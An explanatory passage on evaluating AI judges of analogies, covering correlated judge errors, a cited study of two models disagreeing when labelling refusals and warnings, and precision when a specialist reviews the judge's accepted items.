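With $b = 0.4$, independent judges ($r = 0$) would both accept 16% of the invalid analogies, or about 11 of 70. In the example with the blind spot, $r$ is 0.6 and both judges accept about 21. A developer with a labelled test set can count the invalid analogies that two judges both accept and compare the count with the 11 expected from independent judges.

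Counting how often two judges agree is less useful than checking them against labels. In *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 judged whether a model's answer refused a request, warned of danger or urged caution. They agreed on 77% of answers, though the researchers had predicted at least 85%. Since each answer needed a yes or a no, one judge must have been wrong on each of the other 23%. Both could also have been wrong on some of the 77%.

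A second check is more likely to make different mistakes from the first if it uses different information. For example, one judge could read the finished explanation while another sees only the table of correspondences, so that persuasive prose can't affect its verdict. A detector of false facts would help only with invalid analogies that also contain a factual error. Two people who know little about circuits can miss the same errors as easily as two models can.

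A specialist in the target's field could then check the 55 analogies that the first judge accepted. If the specialist accepted 95% of the sound ones and 10% of the invalid ones, and made mistakes independently of the judge, about 26 sound and 3 invalid analogies would remain, for a precision of 90%. Using the judge first would leave the specialist 45 fewer analogies to read, but it would lose the 3 sound ones that the judge rejected.
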